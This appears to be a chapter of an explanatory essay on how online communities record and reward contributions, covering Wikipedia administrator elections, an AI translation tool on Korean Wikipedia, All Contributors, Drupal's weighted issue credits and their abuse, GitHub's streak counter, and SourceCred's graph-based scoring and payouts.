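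A published guide lists what voters look for in candidates, including varied experience, polite dealings with others and help with chores. In *Mopping Up*, Burke and Kraut (2008) compared the guide with the outcomes of nearly all 1,551 candidacies on English Wikipedia between January 2006 and October 2007. They counted each candidate's past edits of different kinds and estimated how each count related to the chance of success, holding the other counts constant.

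Edit counts mattered, despite the jokes about editcountitis. Successful candidates for administrator had about twice as many edits as unsuccessful ones. An extra 3,800 edits to articles was associated with about a 10 percentage point higher chance of success, and experience in three or four more areas of the site with about a 5 point higher chance.

The strongest predictor of promotion was how often candidates explained their edits. Editors can add a summary when they save a change, and candidates had done so for 80 per cent of their edits on average. Those who had done so for every edit had a chance of promotion about 25 percentage points higher than the average candidate. Using the word "thanks" in 39 more summaries was associated with a chance nearly 8 points higher.

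Anyone who wanted to become an administrator could see from these figures that typing "thanks" 39 times, which takes a few minutes, was easier than making 3,800 more edits to articles, which takes months. Burke and Kraut thought their formula could help voters as a dashboard of candidates' statistics, but admitted that editors might then game it in this way. The word "thanks" probably predicted success because considerate people used it without thinking about elections, so voters would learn nothing from it if every candidate used it to raise a score.

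Chores helped much less than the guide implied. Neither undoing vandalism nor welcoming newcomers had a significant effect on the chance of promotion. Yet undoing vandalism accounts for about 8 per cent of the codes in the barnstar study, so editors appreciated the people who did it. They thanked these people without making them administrators, which is possible only because a barnstar has no fixed value in an election.

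Candidates who had taken part in formal dispute resolution did worse. Having about 47 more edits to the arbitration, mediation and etiquette pages was associated with a 6-point lower chance of success, even though, under the guide, candidates are supposed to handle conflict properly. Voters may have been punishing candidates for taking quarrels to the right place. But the edit counts don't show whether an editor reported a bully, was the bully replying to the report, or was a patient outsider who settled the matter. A person reading the edits could tell within minutes. A formula that subtracted points for these edits would discourage all three.

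The formula predicted the outcome correctly for 75.6 per cent of candidacies. Predicting failure every time would have been right for 58 per cent, and using edit count raised that to about 66 per cent. A handful of simple counts therefore captured a good deal of what voters wanted, though the formula still got about one candidacy in four wrong. Burke and Kraut left out trustworthiness and article quality, which the guide also mentions, because they couldn't measure either with simple edit counts. They also point out that they didn't predict which candidates would be good administrators.

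Their estimates for particular kinds of work are less certain than they look. The blogger paolo (2010), reviewing the same researchers' companion paper *Taking up the mop*, reports that policy work predicted success only from 2006 onwards. In *Mopping Up*, which covers the same elections, the estimated effect of policy work is positive but could be due to chance, so the two papers leave it unclear whether doing more policy work would help a candidate.

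Standards also rose. Up to the end of 2005, 75.5 per cent of candidates succeeded, but in 2006 and 2007 only 42 per cent did. Wikipedia's founder had once called the role "no big deal", but some early administrators later doubted that they would pass if they stood again. They kept their powers. Two editors with identical records could therefore have different standing because one had applied two years earlier, and no measure of their work would explain the difference.

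### Articles written with AI

Counting edits or text was always a crude way to estimate effort, but before language models, somebody at least had to type the text. In 2025 a Korean Wikipedia editor, with support from the association Wikimedia Korea, released WikiVault, a tool that uses a language model to translate English articles or draft new ones. In *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model*, Song, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied the tool's first ten months, when 55 people used it, most of them experienced editors.

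How much those 55 people contributed with the tool depends on the unit of measurement. They made 0.6 per cent of all edits, 11.1 per cent of new articles and 27 per cent of the text that editors added. A WikiVault edit added about 23,000 bytes on average, compared with about 400 for any other edit. A translated article therefore counts the same as an added comma when edits are the unit, but more than fifty ordinary edits when text is the unit, even though a machine wrote its first draft.

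The people who check the result would get little credit under either count. A reviewer who spends an evening on a long translation and removes two false sentences has made one or two edits and shortened the article. The developers had foreseen that someone could create articles quickly and leave others to clean up, so they made users find the tool in their settings and switch it on, and displayed a notice telling them to review every translation. Users still began to produce translations faster than the community could review them. Editors organised new review drives and eventually limited how much people could use WikiVault.

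By other measures the tool did well. The articles were longer than comparable ones and attracted many readers, and the tool's users spent more of their time reviewing. But the ten people Song and colleagues interviewed had all used WikiVault, and one later joined the research team. Editors who had to check the tool's output but had never used it might have described it less favorably.

AI also weakens the signs editors and software use to judge an article. Song and colleagues note that good grammar, clear structure and what look like proper sources no longer show that someone took care. Software that predicts an article's quality relies on similar signals, including length, structure and sourcing. A generated draft can have all of these before anyone has checked any of its facts.

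The Korean editors could identify WikiVault edits because the software tags each one. Text pasted from an ordinary chatbot has no such tag, so researchers have to guess from the style. *TSM-Bench* (2026), a test of software for detecting such text, cites a 2024 estimate that about 5 per cent of new Wikipedia articles might be AI-generated. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is probably out of date. English Wikipedia now allows AI text only under narrow conditions, and its administrators can quickly delete generated pages that no human has reviewed. To apply that rule, they have to work out whether anyone read the page before posting it, which the edit history doesn't record.

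## Drupal, All Contributors and GitHub: recording open-source work

An open-source project publishes its code for anyone to read, use and change. Like Wikipedia, it keeps a public history of saved changes, called commits, each listing its author and the lines changed. GitHub, the largest site for such projects, lists the 100 people with the most commits to a project, so a visitor who wants to know who made the software will probably look there.

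Suppose an online shop loses every order from a customer with an apostrophe in their name. One volunteer realises that five confusing complaints describe the same fault and works out how to reproduce it, which programmers call triage. Another spends two evenings teaching a newcomer how that part of the program works. A designer suggests a clearer error message. A reviewer catches a mistake in the newcomer's first attempt at a fix. The newcomer then corrects the faulty line and adds the new message in a single commit, so the project's history shows only the newcomer's name.

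The history misses the rest of the work because programmers keep it to see and undo changes to files. Triage and mentoring change what people know without altering a file. A designer's wording does end up in a file, but under the name of whoever typed it. Documentation appears only if the project stores its manual with the code, and someone who organises an event leaves no trace, even if half the people there go on to write code.

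A project can't do without this work for long. *Invisible Labor* (2025), based on interviews with 19 current and past contributors, lists administration, websites and coordination among the jobs that keep projects going. Bianca Trinkenreich and colleagues interviewed 17 invited speakers at OSCON, a large open-source conference, for a 2020 study that Trinkenreich summarises in *Please Don't Go* (2021). Some had made their careers in roles that didn't involve writing software. The study found that projects depended on this work but largely failed to acknowledge the people who did it. Conference speakers are people who succeeded, so the study doesn't show how many others tried to build such a career and gave up.

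Trinkenreich and Gerosa (2021), in *Pots of Gold at the End of the Rainbow*, point out that projects display counts of commits and lines of code, and also use similar measures to promote contributors to maintainers, who decide which changes go into the software. The successful contributors interviewed for the paper defined success much more broadly.

### All Contributors

All Contributors is a standard for listing everyone who helped a project and how they helped. The project keeps a file with people's names and, beside each name, one or more of 32 labels, such as code, design, translation, mentoring, answering questions, organising events and finding funding. Somebody on the project has to add each label, often by asking a bot to edit the file. The labels don't show how much someone did, so a person who corrected one page of the manual and a person who wrote all of it can both have the documentation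 label.

In *Which contributions count?*, Young, Trujillo and colleagues (2021) compared the All Contributors labels with GitHub's own records to see what the labels added. They found 6,349 projects with an All Contributors file in its usual place, discarded broken files and suspected copies, and kept 2,855. For each project, they compared three lists of people: those in the file, GitHub's top committers, and everyone who had left any trace on the project's GitHub page, including comments.

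The file listed more people than GitHub's list of top committers in 29.5 per cent of projects, and more than the list of everyone who had left a trace on GitHub in 8.1 per cent. Some of the people it added had suggested ideas or tested the software without leaving any such trace. Whether a person had one label was also only weakly related to whether they had another, which suggests that the labels recorded different kinds of work and were not just other names for programming.

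But the most common labels among people missing from GitHub's records included code, documentation and finding bugs. Young and colleagues think that many of these people had worked outside GitHub, for example on a project that only posts copies of its code there. In most projects, everyone in the file had also contributed code. The code history therefore left out little in most of these projects and a great deal in a few.

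All Contributors was also the least generous of the three lists on average, and left out some people who had written code. Young and colleagues suggest that projects may reserve the labels for contributions they consider substantial, or that nobody may get round to adding people. If a volunteer who did a month of triage isn't in the file, a reader can't tell whether the project judged the work too small or forgot to add them.

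The study probably overstates how widely projects give credit for work other than code, since it covers only projects that chose to adopt the scheme. Well over half of them used JavaScript or TypeScript, whose programmers have a reputation for collaborating. The scheme's list also has no specific label for calming an argument between two contributors, although a project could file that under project management or invent a label, as some did for marketing.

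### How Drupal credits an issue

Drupal is free software for building websites, and more than a million sites use it. Its contributors discuss each bug, task or proposal on a page called an issue. When a maintainer closes an issue, they tick the names of the people who helped resolve it, and each of them receives a credit. According to *Granting credit to issue contributors*, nobody gets a credit automatically, not even the person who opened the issue. A maintainer can also credit someone who never commented on the issue but solved the same problem elsewhere.

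This lets Drupal credit much of the work in the apostrophe example. For Drupal core, the central software that every Drupal site runs, *How credit is granted for Drupal core issues* lists thoughtful triage, mentoring, design work, careful testing and useful reviews among the contributions that usually earn credit. A comment with only the words "Looks good" earns none. People can also earn credit for a conversation held elsewhere if it led to a decision and someone wrote down who took part.

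Contributors can even open an issue just to record work so that the credit system can count it. Members of Drupal's security team meet every two weeks to sort through private reports of security flaws. A contributor, benjifisher, opened an issue about these meetings, arguing that they deserved credit like any other contribution meeting. A maintainer credited three people and closed the issue.

A credit doesn't reflect how much work a person did. In *Who sponsors Drupal development? (2020-2021 edition)*, Drupal's founder, Dries Buytaert, admitted that one person might work for several weeks and another for ten minutes, and each receive one credit. He also listed work the system missed, including translations and anything done on GitHub. The head of one Irish agency told him that more of its contributions had moved to GitHub, so its credits would have fallen even if its staff were working just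 as hard.

### From credits to company rank

Contributors can attribute each credit to their employer, a client, their own free time or a combination of these. The Drupal Association, the non-profit that supports the project, runs the Marketplace, a directory of companies that build Drupal sites. The directory used to list companies alphabetically, but in September 2015 the Association began ranking them by their recent issue credits. It later added other contributions to the ranking.

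Drupal also weighted credits by task. For most projects, the weight depended on how many websites used the software. The scale in the Drupal Association's *Contribution Credit Weight and Impact on Ranking* gave an issue 3 credits if 300,000 sites used the software and 2 if 200,000 did, with a minimum of 1. Core issues earned 10. Other work earned fixed amounts: 10 credits for a published account of a successful Drupal 10 site, 25 for organising a local meetup and 220 for organising a DrupalCon, the project's main conference.

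Buytaert defended weighting credit by how widely a project is used, arguing that a change to popular software affects more people and that it is usually harder to get a change accepted into core. Both claims are true on average, but the weight applies to every issue in a project, however small. A volunteer who spends three weeks rebuilding a module that 50,000 sites use earns 1 credit, while one who spends an afternoon on a small but useful fix to core earns the full core rate. Robert Owen's inspectors, by contrast, examined each item before deciding how many hours it was worth.

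In October 2026 the Association raised the weight of a core issue from 10 credits to 15, and the weight of a core security advisory (a public notice of a flaw and its fix) from 50 to 150. According to TheDropTimes' *Drupal Triples Core Security Credits and Expands Sponsorship Recognition* (2026), the Association wanted the weights to reflect the effort involved, and noted that people were sending the security team a growing number of AI-generated reports. Some companies' rankings changed immediately.

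Because companies compete for position, raising the weight of one kind of work lowers the relative value of all the others. A DrupalCon had been worth as much as 22 core issues. After the weight of core issues rose, it still earned 220 credits, but that equalled fewer than 15 core issues. Something similar happened in a Chinese production team when the recorder gave one household extra points.

The Drupal Association can also raise the credit for particular jobs. Its *Introducing the bounty program* announced five times the normal credit for fixing a few chosen bugs, one of which stopped people saving translated pages after an upgrade. Twin Oaks had raised the credit for jobs that too few members signed up for, whereas the Association's staff chose which bugs earned extra credit.

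The credit system has since spread to publicity. TheDropTimes' *Drupal Association Names Drupal 12 Launch as Next Advocacy Theme* (2026) reports that in the first month of a programme that rewards people for promoting Drupal, 150 social media entries earned 459 credits, or about 3 each. If these credits count towards rank in the same way as issue credits, an average social media entry is worth about as much as three bug fixes in a little-used module. The Association does review each entry for its substance and audience response.

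### What a high rank is worth

A company can't sell its credits, so they aren't strictly a convertible reward. But Mike Herchel, a member of the Drupal Association's board, wrote that a higher rank leads to more job opportunities. Credits also help a company qualify as a Drupal Certified Partner, and some clients look at contributions directly. According to Buytaert, the drug company Pfizer works only with agencies that contribute to Drupal. A company's membership payments to the Association also raise its rank in proportion to the amount, though the Association says that a very active contributor will rise much further than a company that only pays.

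A company's credits may come from very few people. Jason (2026), in *Drupal Contribution Audit 2026 Shows Maintainers' Share of Core Credit*, examined 2,515 core issues and the 10,933 credits that maintainers had granted on them up to September 2026. Ten of the 1,568 people credited held 43.9 per cent of the total, an average of about 480 credits each, compared with about 4 for everyone else. Six of the top ten companies got nearly all their credits from one or two people. In June 2026 one senior contributor began attributing work to Tag1 Consulting instead of Third and Grove, and about 340 of that person's credits went to Tag1 over the next few months. A client who chose Third and Grove for its rank might have been relying on work by someone who no longer credited the company.

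All ten are also listed as core maintainers. Maintainers do much of the hardest work, so they would probably lead any fair ranking. But the core maintainers who decide on credit can receive it for their own reviews, and they are the people most likely to notice their close colleagues' work. Experienced Wikipedia editors likewise received most of the barnstars, but Drupal credit, unlike a barnstar, can help a contributor's employer win contracts.

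### Paid and volunteer work

Most of the recorded work is paid. In the year to June 2021, 68 per cent of the credits for which contributors gave this information were for purely sponsored work and 16 per cent for purely volunteer work. The rest were for a mixture of the two, as when a programmer fixes a bug for a client and then improves the fix in unpaid time. Two years earlier, Buytaert had also found that most contributions were sponsored, in *Who sponsors Drupal development? (2018-2019 edition)*.

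The true volunteer share is probably higher than 16 per cent. Buytaert says volunteers spend a lot of their time on events and mentoring, and many event organisers and speakers don't record what they do. Companies have a commercial reason to make sure their staff claim every credit, but volunteers have no such incentive.

The ability to volunteer is also unequal. People who didn't identify as men made less than 9 per cent of the recorded contributions, and women did relatively more sponsored and less volunteer work than men. Buytaert attributes this to men having more free time, since women do more than twice as much unpaid housework and childcare. If so, a volunteer's low credit total may depend more on childcare duties than on how much the volunteer cares about Drupal.

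More recent figures aren't broken down in the same way. The Drupal Association counted 8,819 contributors in 2025 and said that its 114 certified partners delivered 76 per cent of contributions. In Jason's audit, nearly three in ten core credits had no company attached. Some of these must be for volunteer work, but paid programmers can also leave their company's name off.

### Renamed files and empty requests

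A company that wants a higher rank can have its staff fix serious bugs or look for hundreds of changes that take a minute each. The Drupal Association's *Abuse of the Contribution Credit system* lists examples of people seeking credit for little or no work. They renamed instruction files from README.txt to README.md, opened merge requests that contained no changes, reposted other people's work, and said they had tested a fix when they clearly hadn't. Some posted AI-generated code without checking it or saying where it came from.

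Only some of this is dishonest. Renaming the file is a real change, and a maintainer may welcome it once. But a person has to open, read and answer each submission, so a hundred of them create extra work for the maintainers whose own work the credits are meant to encourage. The Drupal Association's *Ensuring a fair Drupal contribution credit system* acknowledges that relying only on people to police large numbers of superficial submissions can lead to burnout. It also says that the financial incentive behind the submissions is there "by design", because it persuades companies to contribute.

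The Drupal Association first tried to correct the weights. Its *Contribution credit tune up*, in October 2019, increased the difference in weight between popular and little-used software, partly because of concerns about gaming. Sending trivial fixes to hundreds of obscure modules became less worthwhile, but a trivial fix to one of the most popular modules now earned more credit, so a company had a reason to move its one-minute changes there.

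Later it changed the form that maintainers fill in. The software used to tick a contributor's name in advance for certain kinds of activity, and a maintainer had to remove the tick to refuse credit. Now maintainers have to add the tick themselves. If a busy maintainer does nothing, a company that posted an empty request gets no credit, but neither does a volunteer who wrote a careful review.

The rules against abuse mainly target companies, since they gain from a higher rank. After a first warning, the company receives training material and may lose the credits in question. A second warning brings negative credits, which cancel what it gained, and a third brings a larger deduction and removal from the Marketplace for at least a week. After that, the Association can remove the company for six months or longer. To return, the company must present a plan for retraining its staff and show 20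 issues on which they contributed properly. Individuals usually get advice or a temporary block, on the assumption that many are beginners whose employer told them to collect credits.

It is unclear how common the abuse is. Buytaert wrote in 2021 that a few people and companies tried it each year, but the Association has since needed a four-step system of penalties, which it still describes as under development. The Association also says the credits have led companies to contribute more and helped important contributors find sponsors. That is plausible, but without data on similar companies that had no ranking to climb, nobody can tell how much of the work the ranked companies would have done anyway.

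### GitHub's streak counter

Until May 2016, every GitHub profile showed the person's longest streak of consecutive days with a contribution and the length of their current streak. Making one commit, opening an issue or proposing a change each day was enough to keep a streak going. A long streak earned no money or privileges, although an employer might see it on a job applicant's profile.

GitHub removed both numbers on 19 May 2016 without warning, so developers couldn't have adjusted their behaviour beforehand. In *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020) treated the removal as a natural experiment, meaning a change that researchers didn't arrange but can study much as they would an experiment. They reconstructed the daily streaks of 433,138 developers from public records. They included only people who had given a location, because they needed it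 to work out the local date of each commit. A commit made on Monday evening in San Francisco, for example, carries Tuesday's date in GitHub's records.

Long streaks became rarer after the change. Among streaks of at least 14 days, 4.4 per cent of those begun in early 2016 lasted more than 100 days, compared with 2.0 per cent of those begun in early 2017. But this affected few people, since even before the change only about one streak in 200 lasted more than a week.

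Days with exactly one contribution also became less common, falling from 36 per cent to 32 per cent of days in streaks of 60 days or more. Before the change, they were especially common towards the end of a long streak, when a developer had the most to lose by taking a day off. This is the clearest sign that some people had been contributing just to extend their streaks. But most of these days remained after GitHub removed the counter, so a single contribution on a given day is weak evidence that the developer was trying to keep up a streak.

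The evidence on weekends is less convincing. The share of contributions made at weekends fell from 21.88 per cent in the year before the change to 21.79 per cent in the year after, and by about a third of a percentage point among people with streaks of at least 20 days. When Moldon and colleagues looked only at the weeks around the removal, they estimated a larger drop, about 10 percentage points with one week on each side and 2.4 with three. The first week after the change ended with the Memorial Day weekend in the United States, when many developers would have rested anyway. When they repeated the calculation with false dates, they found no drop as large earlier in 2016 but found similar ones that September and October.

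Developers may also have copied one another's streaks. Before the change, 38.6 per cent of people who had kept up a streak of at least eight days had a mutual follower who had done the same, about twice the share expected by chance. A year later the figure was 26.5 per cent, still nearly twice the chance level. The tendency of people with streaks to be connected to one another weakened more clearly for longer streaks, which fits the idea that people had been trying to match the numbers on their friends' profiles.

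Some developers kept their streaks going without GitHub's counter. The researchers followed more than 1,600 people who had joined challenges to write code for 100 days in a row. Many gave up when the counter disappeared, but others still reached 100 days, and many of those stopped before day 105. These developers had used the number to keep a promise to themselves, and they could count the days on their own.

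The study has no control group, because everyone lost the counter at once. Differences between 2016 and 2017 could therefore reflect other changes during that year. GitHub also kept a coloured calendar of each person's activity, so people could still show off a long streak, and the study may underestimate the effect of removing every such display. Developers in China kept up streaks at about the same rate as before, which the researchers tentatively attribute to longer working hours.

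No one measured whether the work got better or worse. Moldon and colleagues think it unlikely that people who logged in to make one contribution did anything very useful. Some probably changed a comma, but a one-line change can matter a great deal, as it did for the shop that lost its orders. The records also can't show whether developers were happier once they could take a Sunday off.

### One month under three schemes

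Suppose Ana spends 20 days helping a newcomer with a difficult fix to Drupal core. Over the same 20 days, Ben renames one README file a day, each in a different little-used module. All Contributors would give Ana a label for mentoring and might give Ben one for documentation. A reader of the labels would know that Ana and Ben did different things, but not that Ana's work took weeks and Ben's took 20 minutes.

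Under Drupal's weights, Ana's share in the core issue earns 15 credits. Ben earns 20 if the maintainers tick his name each time. Under the current rules against abuse, they shouldn't, and Ben's company could lose credits if he continues. So Ana ranks first only when people overrule the weighted count. Before 2016, GitHub would have shown a 20-day streak for Ben and none for Ana, who spent the time talking and reading, and no maintainer could have corrected this.

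All Contributors gives Ben the least reason to carry on, because he has the label after the first file. But a project that wanted to divide money or votes would learn little from the label about how much each person had done. Some projects have since tried to measure this by computing scores from a graph of contributions, or have attached token payments to contributions.

With both Drupal's counts and GitHub's streak, one more small contribution always raised the number. Some developers made token contributions to keep a streak alive on GitHub, where there was no contract to win, which suggests that tying credit to business doesn't fully explain Drupal's trouble. It probably does explain the organised, company-wide farming, because the commercial reward made it worthwhile for a company to assign staff to the task. Keeping up a streak mostly took some of a developer's free evenings.

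## SourceCred: computing credit from a graph of contributions

A Drupal credit counts the same whether it took ten minutes or three weeks to earn. SourceCred, an open-source tool whose code dates from 2018, was built to calculate how much each person deserved. It collects the links people make as they work, such as a code change that mentions a bug report or a reader's like on a forum post. A contribution scores highly if other high-scoring contributions link to it. If the fix for the online shop's lost orders mentions the bug report, part of the credit for the fix goes to the volunteer who wrote the report, even though the volunteer never touched the code.

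*Why SourceCred Failed*, a review for people who build tools for online organisations, traces the project to 2017. Juan Benet of Protocol Labs, a software company, wanted to pay contributors who weren't employees, and a Google programmer known as Dandelion was working on SourceCred as a side project. Protocol Labs later funded it. In *SourceCred Manifesto* (teamdandelion, 2018), the founder promised credit for maintenance, community support and outreach as well as new features. Projects would also pass 20 per cent of the tokens they issued to the software they depended on.

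### How links become a score

SourceCred represents every contribution and every person as a node in a graph, connected by directed edges. A forum post, for example, has edges to its author, the post it answers and anyone it mentions. Plugins collect these links from GitHub, Discourse forums and Discord chat servers.

The software then scores the nodes with a modified form of PageRank, the method Google devised to rank a web page by the rank of the pages that link to it. *Beyond Code Contributions* (2026), a study of influence in large open-source projects, applies ordinary PageRank to contributors with this formula, given here in words:

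score of a node = (1 − d) ÷ N + d × (sum of what other nodes pass to it)

N is the number of nodes, and d is 0.85 in that study. Each node divides its score among its outgoing edges in proportion to their weights. Since every score depends on other scores, the computer starts with a guess and recalculates until the scores stop changing.

The first term gives every node the same small starting amount, but SourceCred instead lets each community decide which contributions "mint" new Cred, as the score is called, and how much. A community might let merged code mint a lot and a chat message nothing. Protocol Labs Research's *SourceCred* (2020) explains that every node returns a fixed fraction of its score, called alpha, to a common pool, which redistributes it to the contributions that mint. The node's outgoing edges share the rest in proportion to their weights. If alpha is 0.1 and a node has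 four edges with weights of 1, 1, 2 and 4, 10 per cent of its score goes back to the pool and the edges carry 11.25, 11.25, 22.5 and 45 per cent.

A high alpha keeps Cred close to the contributions that minted it, while a low alpha lets Cred travel through many links and makes it matter less which contributions mint. As a last step, the software rescales the scores so that people's Cred adds up to the total minted. It also keeps a separate node for each person in each week and lets some Cred pass between neighbouring weeks, because someone who posts a finished piece of work on Monday probably did most of it the week before.

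### One code change under different weights

Suppose Lena writes a code change. Omar reviews it, then writes a forum post that explains and links to it, and one reader likes the post. The community has set a code change to mint 6 Cred, a review 2 and a like 2. The like's Cred enters the graph at the post. The review and the post each have an edge of weight 3 to Omar and an edge of weight 1 to Lena's change. Alpha is a fifth. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that Lena and Omar return all their Cred to the pool, although in the real system some would flow on to things they had made or liked.

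The review has 2 Cred and returns 0.4 to the pool. Of the remaining 1.6, three-quarters (1.2) goes to Omar and a quarter (0.4) to the code change. The post's 2 Cred is divided the same way. The code change therefore has 6.8 Cred, its own 6 plus 0.4 each from the review and the post. It returns a fifth to the pool and passes the other 5.44 to Lena. Omar has 2.4. Lena and Omar together have 7.84, but the community minted 10, so the software multiplies both scores by 10 ÷ 7.84, which gives Lena 6.94 Cred and Omar 3.06.

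Another community might care more about explaining its work to the public, so it might have each code change mint 2 Cred and each like mint 6. The table shows how a $1,000 payment would be split in proportion to each person's Cred.

| Weights | Lena | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Change 6, review 2, like 2 | $694 | $306 |
| Change 2, review 2, like 6 | $375 | $625 |
| As in the second row, but all edges weigh the same | $565 | $435 |

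Lena and Omar did the same work in every row. The graph records who wrote, reviewed and liked what, but people had to decide whether a code change was worth three likes or a third of one. They also had to decide how to split the credit for a post between its author and the work it describes. In the last row, that choice alone puts Lena ahead again.

SourceCred acknowledged in its documentation that scoring people by algorithm sounds "a little dystopian", and answered that each community sets its own weights. Many found this hard to do. Alec LaLonde and Seth Benton, two major contributors to the project, later proposed ways to improve it. As LaLonde and Benton, in *PIG*, explain, some communities lacked the technical skill, some couldn't get the scores they wanted by adjusting the weights, and others couldn't agree on what to change. The example suggests why adjustment was difficult. Raising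 the weight of a like sends Cred to Lena as well as Omar, because the post links to her work, and in a graph with thousands of nodes nobody could easily predict who would gain. (Deep Funding, a later scheme, uses AI models to propose the weights.)

### Recent work and lifetime credit

Nobody can sell or transfer Cred, but communities can use it to distribute a token called Grain. In SourceCred's own community, sponsors' money kept each Grain worth a dollar, which made it a convertible reward. SourceCred's *How Grain Works* describes three ways of dividing it:

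- IMMEDIATE pays people in proportion to the Cred they earned in the past week.
- BALANCED tries to make each person's lifetime Grain match their share of lifetime Cred.
- RECENT counts all of last week's Cred but progressively less from earlier weeks.

How much Grain a newcomer receives depends on the policy. Suppose a veteran has earned 900 Cred and received 900 Grain, then takes a week off. A newcomer earns 50 Cred that week, and the community distributes 300 Grain. Under IMMEDIATE, the newcomer gets all of it. BALANCED instead aims to divide all 1,200 Grain issued so far in proportion to total Cred, which entitles the veteran to about 1,137 and the newcomer to about 63. Since the veteran already has 900, about 237 of the week's 300 Grain goes to the veteran and 63 to the newcomer.

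If the community distributes only 40 Grain, the veteran's fair share of the total is about 891, less than the 900 already received, so the newcomer gets all 40. Under BALANCED, then, early members continue to receive Grain for old work when a community issues Grain faster than its members earn Cred, but not when Cred grows faster.

BALANCED also lets a community correct its mistakes, because the software recalculates everyone's past Cred when the weights change. Suppose the community pays out $1,000 according to the second row of the table, then decides that it undervalued code and adopts the first row. After a second $1,000 payout, Lena should have about $1,388 in total and Omar $612. Omar already has $625, so Lena receives all of the second payout. IMMEDIATE would never make up the difference. But under BALANCED, a contributor can lose their next payment because other members changed their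 minds about work done a year ago.

RECENT is a compromise that gives older Cred less weight. With a weekly decay of 50 per cent, Cred from the week before last counts half, Cred from the week before that a quarter, and so on. If someone who had earned 100 Cred a week for years stopped just as the only other contributor started earning 100 a week, the one who stopped would get half the payout in the first week away, a quarter in the second and an eighth in the third.

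SourceCred at first paid 80 per cent of its Grain by the BALANCED method and 20 per cent by IMMEDIATE. According to *Why SourceCred Failed*, the recommended mix became 25 per cent BALANCED and 75 per cent RECENT in 2021. The change was better for newcomers but left less time to find out whether a popular contribution was any good before paying for it. Geo Web, another project that used the tool, based 75 per cent of its payments on the past week alone.

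### Work that nobody did online

The plugins can't detect a telephone call that calms two angry contributors. Protocol Labs Research acknowledged that people would always have to enter some contributions by hand, and that ways to credit work that is hard to quantify were still under discussion. The "initiatives" plugin let communities add such work to the graph, but SourceCred still described it as being in alpha, an early test stage. *How Cred Works* says SourceCred was also building an editor, the "Creditor", for contributions such as organising meetings and giving emotional support.

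Anyone who enters the telephone call has to choose how much Cred it mints. If they choose 2, they value it the same as Omar's review, and nothing in the algorithm helps them decide. Somebody also has to know about the call and record it, as with the labels of All Contributors. The manifesto had promised credit for community support from the beginning, but support earned Cred automatically only if it happened on a platform that a plugin could read.

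### The project pays its own contributors

In 2019, SourceCred's team began using its algorithm to pay its own contributors, an experiment it called the CredSperiment. The team wanted a measure robust enough to pay people without distorting their behaviour, and thought the only way to know whether it had one was to try it.

About a year later, the founder wrote on the forum of Yearn, a cryptocurrency finance project that was considering the tool, that SourceCred had distributed about $700,000 through the algorithm in roughly a year without any serious gaming. The team had started with $500 in the first week and worked up to $25,000 a week. In the same thread, *1 Ways to Reward your Contributors (the last one will SHOCK you)*, the founder compared SourceCred to Google's search engine, which is still useful even though spammers manipulate it all the time.

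The founder was recommending the tool to a possible user, and the team judged for itself what counted as serious. "Gaming" may also be the wrong word for much of what went wrong. A university ethnographer studied the community, and *Why SourceCred Failed* summarises the problems that members described. They found their scores hard to understand, which made them anxious. People who organised meetings, designed things or managed projects earned little unless they publicised their work on Discord, which put quiet members at a disadvantage. Some thought the algorithm rewarded socialising more than work on the product. It was hard to agree on a direction because anyone could turn up and earn a share. Members also couldn't predict their pay from week to week.

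None of this required cheating, since the weights rewarded a member who posted a cheerful update every day and collected likes for it. MetaGame, another online community that paid people through SourceCred, had a similar problem because members who spent more time working had less time to report their work, and so earned less. In both communities, members earned more by concentrating on the work that the system could count.

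### Likes from extra accounts

SourceCred advised communities to mint Cred for likes rather than for posts, because anyone can write a hundred poor posts. A like serves as a small review only if it comes from somebody else. Suppose Omar opens three more accounts and likes the post from each. Under the first set of weights, the post now mints 8 Cred instead of 2, and Omar's share of the $1,000 rises from $306 to $484. Lena's Cred also rises, from 6.94 to 8.26, because the post links to her code, but her payment falls to $516.

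SourceCred's founder, posting as decentralion, wrote in *A Radicle Cred Instance* that the project dealt with this by using the trust levels that Discourse gives to forum members. In one trial, a like from an account at level 0 minted nothing, so Omar's new accounts would have been useless. A like from a member at level 1 minted a tenth of the standard amount, and one from a member at level 4 minted one and a half times the standard amount. The most trusted members' likes therefore counted fifteen times as much as those of members at level 1, so established members largely decided whose posts earned money.

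*MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) argues that PageRank alone offers little protection against someone who controls many accounts. An attacker can link two accounts in a loop, so that the same credit passes through them repeatedly and raises their scores each time. The paper suggests that no reputation system can credit every kind of work, manage without a trusted authority and keep out fake accounts all at once. Communities that relied on trust levels had accepted an authority. In the paper's simulated attacks on more than 150 weeks of interactions from MakerDAO, an online organisation that used SourceCred, letting older feedback fade made the scores easier to manipulate.

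Larger payments seem to have attracted more abuse. *Why SourceCred Failed* reports that 1Hive, which was paying out about $2.6 million a year in early 2022, had serious trouble with people gaming its scheme, and that the gaming subsided when the money ran out. The review gives few details, but the 1Hive case makes it harder to generalise from the founder's experience in a community where most people knew one another.

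### MakerDAO's forum

MakerDAO's members vote on how to manage Dai, a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar. They discuss proposals on a forum, and in 2020 MakerDAO began a pilot that paid them for these discussions through SourceCred. The founder told Yearn's members that MakerDAO had distributed about $20,000 without any gaming problems, and told the forum of Radicle, another software project, that feedback had been quite positive. Some people had said the payments helped draw them in.

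*Forum at a Glance* (2022), a weekly digest of MakerDAO's forum, summarises a report on the results by two members, TheExistence and hernandoagf. The scheme cost 75,000 DAI in 2020 and 297,562 DAI in 2021. Only 120 of the 1,157 people with at least 1 Cred had opted in to receive payments. Their individual totals ranged from 21 to 19,372 DAI. The top 12 received as much as the other 108 combined, and 66 people received less than 1,000 DAI each.

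Seven of those 12 already worked for MakerDAO, directly or indirectly. They may well have written the most useful posts, since governing the organisation was part of their job. But they had other reasons to take part, so the report suggested paying less to people who already received money from MakerDAO. That would have left more for everyone else without driving away many of the top contributors.

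The two members compared the activity of 20 contributors before and after their first payment to see whether payment changed behaviour. Four posted more afterwards, five about the same and 11 less. Nor was there a clear improvement in quality, as measured by likes and replies. As with Wikipedia's barnstars, the decline may have followed a busy spell. The prospect of money could also have encouraged contributors before they were paid. Of the 120 people who had opted in, 76 had joined the forum after MakerDAO adopted the algorithm, so the payments may have done more to attract members than to make existing ones work harder.

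The forum as a whole was much busier in 2021 than in 2020. But people and money were pouring into cryptocurrency projects generally, and the report had no similar forum without payments for comparison, so it couldn't show that payment led to more or better posts. This lack of proof is only weak evidence that the scheme had no effect, but MakerDAO was spending nearly 300,000 DAI a year on it and wanted to see a benefit.

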